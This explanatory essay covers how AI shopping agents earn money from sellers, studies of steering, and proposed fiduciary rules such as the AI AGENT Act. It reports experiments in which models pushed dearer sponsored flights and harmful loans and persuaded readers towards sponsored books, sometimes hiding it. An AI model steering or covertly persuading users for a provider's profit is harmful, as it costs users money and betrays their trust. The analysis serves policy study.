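Suppose someone uses a free AI agent to find a laptop, and two shops sell equally good ones. One charges $800 and pays the provider a 2% commission, while the other charges $900 and pays 8%. The provider earns $16 on the first laptop and $72 on the second, so it makes $56 more if it steers the user to the second, and the user pays $100 more.

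If the user also paid a $5 success fee, the provider would collect it whichever laptop the user bought, so it would still prefer the more expensive one. A percentage fee on the $100 saving could change the provider's choice only if it were above 56%. If the second shop raised its commission above about 12.9%, the provider would gain more than $100 by steering the user there, and outbidding the shop would cost the user more than the saving.

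### What reputation has to be worth

A provider that cares only about this sale prefers the more expensive laptop once the commission on it exceeds $16, or about 1.8% of the price. The risk of losing the user raises that threshold. If one user in ten notices the steering and leaves, and each user is worth $200 in future profit, steering costs the provider $20 on average. The second shop then has to pay a commission of more than $36, or 4% of the price.

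At the actual rate of 8%, reputation prevents steering only if each lost user costs the provider at least $560. The provider earns a $16 commission on each honest laptop sale, so a user would have to buy 35 laptops to generate that much, and few people buy that many.

### Equal and unequal commissions

Suppose the user could also have their old laptop repaired for $100, and it would then serve just as well as a new one.

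| Who pays the provider | Provider earns from the $800 laptop | From the $900 laptop | From suggesting the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shop pays 2%, the other 8% | $16 | $72 | $0 |
| Both shops pay 5% | $40 | $45 | $0 |
| Both shops pay $10 per sale | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| The user pays $10 for any recommendation | $10 | $10 | $10 |

When sellers pay different commissions, the provider has an incentive to steer users towards those who pay more. A uniform percentage creates a much weaker incentive to steer users towards more expensive goods. At 5%, the provider earns only $5 extra by steering a user to a product that costs $100 more. If one in ten users notices and leaves, and each would have brought in $50 of future profit, the expected loss cancels that gain. A fixed sum per sale removes the incentive to favour more expensive goods.

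None of the three commissions gives the provider a reason to suggest the repair, which would save the user $700. The provider also has a reason to leave out any shop that pays no commission, however good its offer.

Advertisers often pay for views or clicks instead of sales. A provider paid this way earns more when the user keeps looking, so an answer that settles the question at once can cost it money.

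### How shopping agents earn money

In September 2025, OpenAI launched its first checkout inside ChatGPT and charged shops a small fee for each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI said this was for users' convenience, but it also favoured shops that would pay the fee.

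Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) write in *Just Ask for a Table* that OpenAI then began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reached a reported $100 million in annualised ad revenue within six weeks. According to the marketing firm Goodie, the ads appear below the answer, and OpenAI calls its principle "answer independence".

In May 2025, Google put ads into the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and by December it had extended them to eleven more countries. In May 2026 it presented Universal Cart, a shopping hub whose agents can recommend products. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023. Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 but later retreated from advertising because it was concerned that users would stop trusting its answers.

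Amazon runs a shop, sells advertising and supplies a shopping agent. In May 2026 it combined its shopping features into Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's purchase history to recommend products. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins or advertising deals affect the recommendations.

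A shop can profit from its own agent without any commission. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (2026), Owens and Law cite Walmart's chief executive, who told investors in April that customers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. Some of that gap may exist because people planning larger orders are more likely to ask for help.

### Agents from the platform and agents from outside

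Shahidi and colleagues call an agent run by the platform that hosts the sale, like Amazon's, a "bowling-shoe" agent, because customers borrow it from the place where they use it. It is easy to start using and has access to the platform's data, but it may steer customers towards what the platform prefers and may not consider offers elsewhere.

A "bring-your-own" agent comes from another firm and carries the user's instructions from site to site. It can compare shops, which cannot see or dictate its programming. But the user may have to pay for it, and platforms can slow it down or block it. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, note that a platform gives up profitable chances to steer users when it admits such agents.

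A bring-your-own agent, which the user chooses rather than the store, is not fully independent if its provider earns money from sellers. ChatGPT is such an agent at a Shopify store, and its provider may earn a fee from the store. If the user pays the whole cost, the provider doesn't have this financial reason to prefer one shop, though shops can still try to influence the agent.

Attempts to steer outside agents have some chance of succeeding. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five language models with human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. Like people, the models were less likely to inspect products lower on the list, but the effect was smaller, and they looked at more products overall. Columbia Business School describes tests in which three models, now old, chose products less often with a "Sponsored" badge and more often with an "Overall Pick" badge. A platform could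 therefore steer outside agents more easily with its own endorsements than with labelled ads.

### Whether models steer when told to

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a company that earned extra commission on some airlines. The operator's instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The study ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and level of reasoning.

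Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the dearer flight more than half the time.

| Model | How often it recommended the dearer, sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The models recommended the sponsored flight to users who seemed well off 64% of the time, and to those who seemed poor 49% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. In another test, the sponsors were lenders whose loans would probably harm the user, and GPT-5.1 recommended them 71% of the time.

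View from the Wing, the travel blog behind *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the models were only following instructions, that the test is no evidence that any company steers its users today, and that the cheapest flight is not always the best for the user. The blog is right that the test doesn't show what companies are doing now. But it does show that a provider could steer users with a few sentences of instructions, and that the model may not refuse.

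Maier and colleagues repeated the tests with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0% respectively. Asking for a table takes little effort and protects users who read it before choosing, but it is less useful to those who delegate the whole purchase. The table also did not address the harmful loans, which the two OpenAI models promoted in all 200 trials.

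The exact percentages are uncertain. Maier and colleagues found that small choices in how they ran and scored the tests, which the original paper does not describe, could change a rate by tens of percentage points. GPT-4o's rate was 45% in their version and about 71% in the original, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

### Whether people notice

These tests measure only recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so a reader who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

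| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

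Persuasion had a large effect, while position alone had little. A provider that keeps ads out of the chatbot's own words, as OpenAI says it does, therefore gives up most of this influence. The low detection rates suggest that the one-in-ten chance of discovery in the laptop example is plausible.

The experiment does not establish that readers ended up worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) similarly notes that the product a model selects does not measure the user's benefit. Readers could afterwards swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. But the sponsored books were selected at random and were free to the reader. Sellers who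 pay high commissions must recover the cost somewhere, and a reader who would accept a different free novel might still object to paying $100 more for a laptop.

### Commissions in financial advice

Financial advisers have long earned commissions from the firms whose products they recommend. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani analysed this arrangement in two papers published in 2012. In a simple version of their model, an adviser knows the probability *q* that product A suits the client better than product B. The adviser receives a commission of *a* for selling A and *b* for selling B, and also values a suitable sale at *w*, because of conscience, legal liability or future business. The adviser recommends A if

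*q* > ½ + (*b* − *a*) / (2*w*).

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. If *w* is $100 and B pays $40 more in commission, the adviser recommends A only when at least 70% sure that A is better. Doubling *w* lowers that threshold to 60%.

Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that commissions can sometimes benefit clients. A seller with low costs can afford a higher commission, so commissions can direct clients to the more efficient firm. They can also give an adviser a reason to find out what suits a client, if the adviser earns nothing without a sale. Both benefits depend on clients taking the adviser's motives into account. If clients trust the advice without question, sellers can charge them high prices and share the proceeds with the adviser. Disclosing commissions then protects clients, whereas banning commissions may also remove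 the adviser's reason to find out what suits them.

Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar tested how commissions affect advice by sending people posing as customers to life-insurance agents in India. Most agents recommended policies that were clearly worse for the customer but paid the agent a high commission. When a new rule required agents to disclose the commission on one kind of policy, they recommended other kinds with high commissions that they did not have to disclose. If a rule for AI providers covered only commissions on sales, providers could similarly switch to earning the money from advertising.

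The United Kingdom went further and, since 31 December 2012, has barred advisers from taking commissions from the providers of new retail investments. Advisers must instead agree a charge with the client. A review for the regulator two years later found that sales of products that used to pay high commissions had fallen, which suggests that the commissions had biased the advice.

Some worried that people with small savings would lose access to advice because they could not afford a few hours of an adviser's time. An official review in 2016 reported that the share of firms requiring a portfolio of at least £100,000 had risen from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. The same reform also required advisers to obtain higher qualifications, and some left the profession, so the ban was not the only cause.

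The same problem should be smaller for AI agents, because serving one more user costs the provider a few cents or dollars of computation rather than hours of a professional's time. But many people use free chatbots and might not pay even a small charge, so a ban on payments from sellers could leave them with a worse agent or no agent at all.

### Disclosure, bans and rebates

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. Salvi and colleagues found that the share of people who chose a sponsored book was less than six percentage points lower when they saw a warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and who have an alternative if they dislike what they learn. If an agent completes a purchase on its own, the user may never see the label.

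Disclosure may work better when software reads it. In the tests that Columbia Business School describes, agents avoided products marked "Sponsored", so a user's agent could also discount a recommendation based on the commission. The disclosure would have to state the amount, because "We may earn a commission" is equally true at 2% and at 8%.

A ban on unequal commissions would remove the $56 motive in the laptop example while still letting sellers fund a service that is free to users. The ban would not help the user who should repair the old laptop. Sellers could also evade it by buying advertising, paying for data or offering a bonus for total sales.

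Passing commissions on to the user can remove the provider's incentive to steer without a ban. If the provider hands over the full commission and charges the user $10 for any recommendation, it earns $10 whichever laptop they buy. Before that charge, the $900 laptop costs the user $828 and the $800 laptop costs $784, so the cheaper one still costs $44 less. A partial rebate is much weaker. A provider that keeps half of each commission earns $8 from the $800 laptop and $36 from the $900 one, so it still gains $28 by steering. As with a ban, the user needs to know that the provider receives nothing else.

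### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and estate agents are fiduciaries, which means they must put the client's interests before their own. They break the law if they take secret payments from the other side, whatever their contract says about fees. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a similar duty for the firms that develop AI agents and those that offer them to users, but not for the software itself, which has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. Existing law probably does not impose this duty, so Congress or a regulator would have to create it.

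Their proposal contains four obligations. A firm would have to

- disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent,
- prevent the agent from steering users to its own products or partners in ways that materially harm them,
- use data from the user's tasks only for those tasks, unless the user gives informed consent to more,
- and obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

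The duty would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf, and would start in sectors such as health care and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not expect private lawsuits alone to enforce it, because users can't see the steering and each user loses little. They also want firms to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

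Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a broader law, the AI AGENT Act, which his office released in draft on 29 June 2026. He formally introduced it on 21 July as bill S. 5051, and it was referred to the Commerce Committee the same day, according to the U.S. Senate's record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The Stanford brief, from August, still calls it a draft. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though Warner could then reintroduce it.

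The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let users bring in outside agents. Agent providers would have to register with the FTC. Their agents would have to act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person" and keep records for the user, and could not use the user's data for advertising. No contract or consent form could waive these duties.

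The draft does not ban payments from sellers. According to its explanatory notes, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), providers could earn money from user fees, advertising that does not rely on tracking, and possibly even affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales. Affiliate links would be allowed only if the agent does not put its own interests ahead of the user's. A provider could take 5% from both laptop shops, but it would break the rule if it recommended the $900 laptop because of the 8% commission. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still expects the bill's duties to strain businesses that depend on targeted advertising and push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

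The June wording forbids actions that benefit "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but defines that agent as software. This leaves a gap, because the commission benefits the provider, not the software. Other clauses, which forbid foreseeable harm and actions contrary to the user's reasonable expectations, would probably cover the laptop case, but naming the provider would be clearer.

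The draft also creates a conflict of interest. An independent body could certify agents, and a certified agent would count as compliant unless somebody proved otherwise. The draft bars the certifier from getting most of its revenue from any single provider, but all of it could still come from providers as a group, and they would have reason to prefer a lenient certifier.

### The case against fiduciary duties

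Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, supports the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Goodman writes that an agent's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it acted. Users also want several things at once, such as a low price, good quality and an ethical supplier, and often do not state them. If an agent picks the more expensive laptop because it wrongly guessed that the user cared about the brand, that mistake is hard to distinguish from deliberate steering.

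Goodman also questions whether the FTC can act independently, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may dismiss its commissioners. A registration scheme gives the FTC power over which AI agents may operate, and a politicised FTC could misuse that power.

Even a careful provider cannot fully control what its agents do. A lawyer knows when they are favouring someone else, but a provider might be liable for a preference that arose in training and that it never intended. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or a malicious website manipulates it. Strict duties could lead providers to stop offering free agents, or to make agents ask for approval so often that delegation saves little time.

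Owens and Law, who work for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, reply that if companies cannot ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release them. This goes too far as a general rule, because an agent that sometimes errs can still find better offers than its user would. The argument is more persuasive for investments and loans, where one bad recommendation can cost a great deal. A June statement from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) takes a similar view, singling out financial services as an area where agents should owe a duty of loyalty.

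The difficulty of proving disloyalty also depends on what the law requires a regulator to prove. Nobody can easily show why an agent chose a particular laptop, but the provider's accounts show what each shop paid. An auditor could send the same thousand requests to the agent twice, once with the real commissions and once with all commissions set to the same rate. If the more expensive shop wins far more often with the real commissions, they influence the choice, whether or not anybody intended it. The test needs the provider's cooperation, which a law could require, and it would not detect a preference for buying over repairing, because both versions reward a sale.
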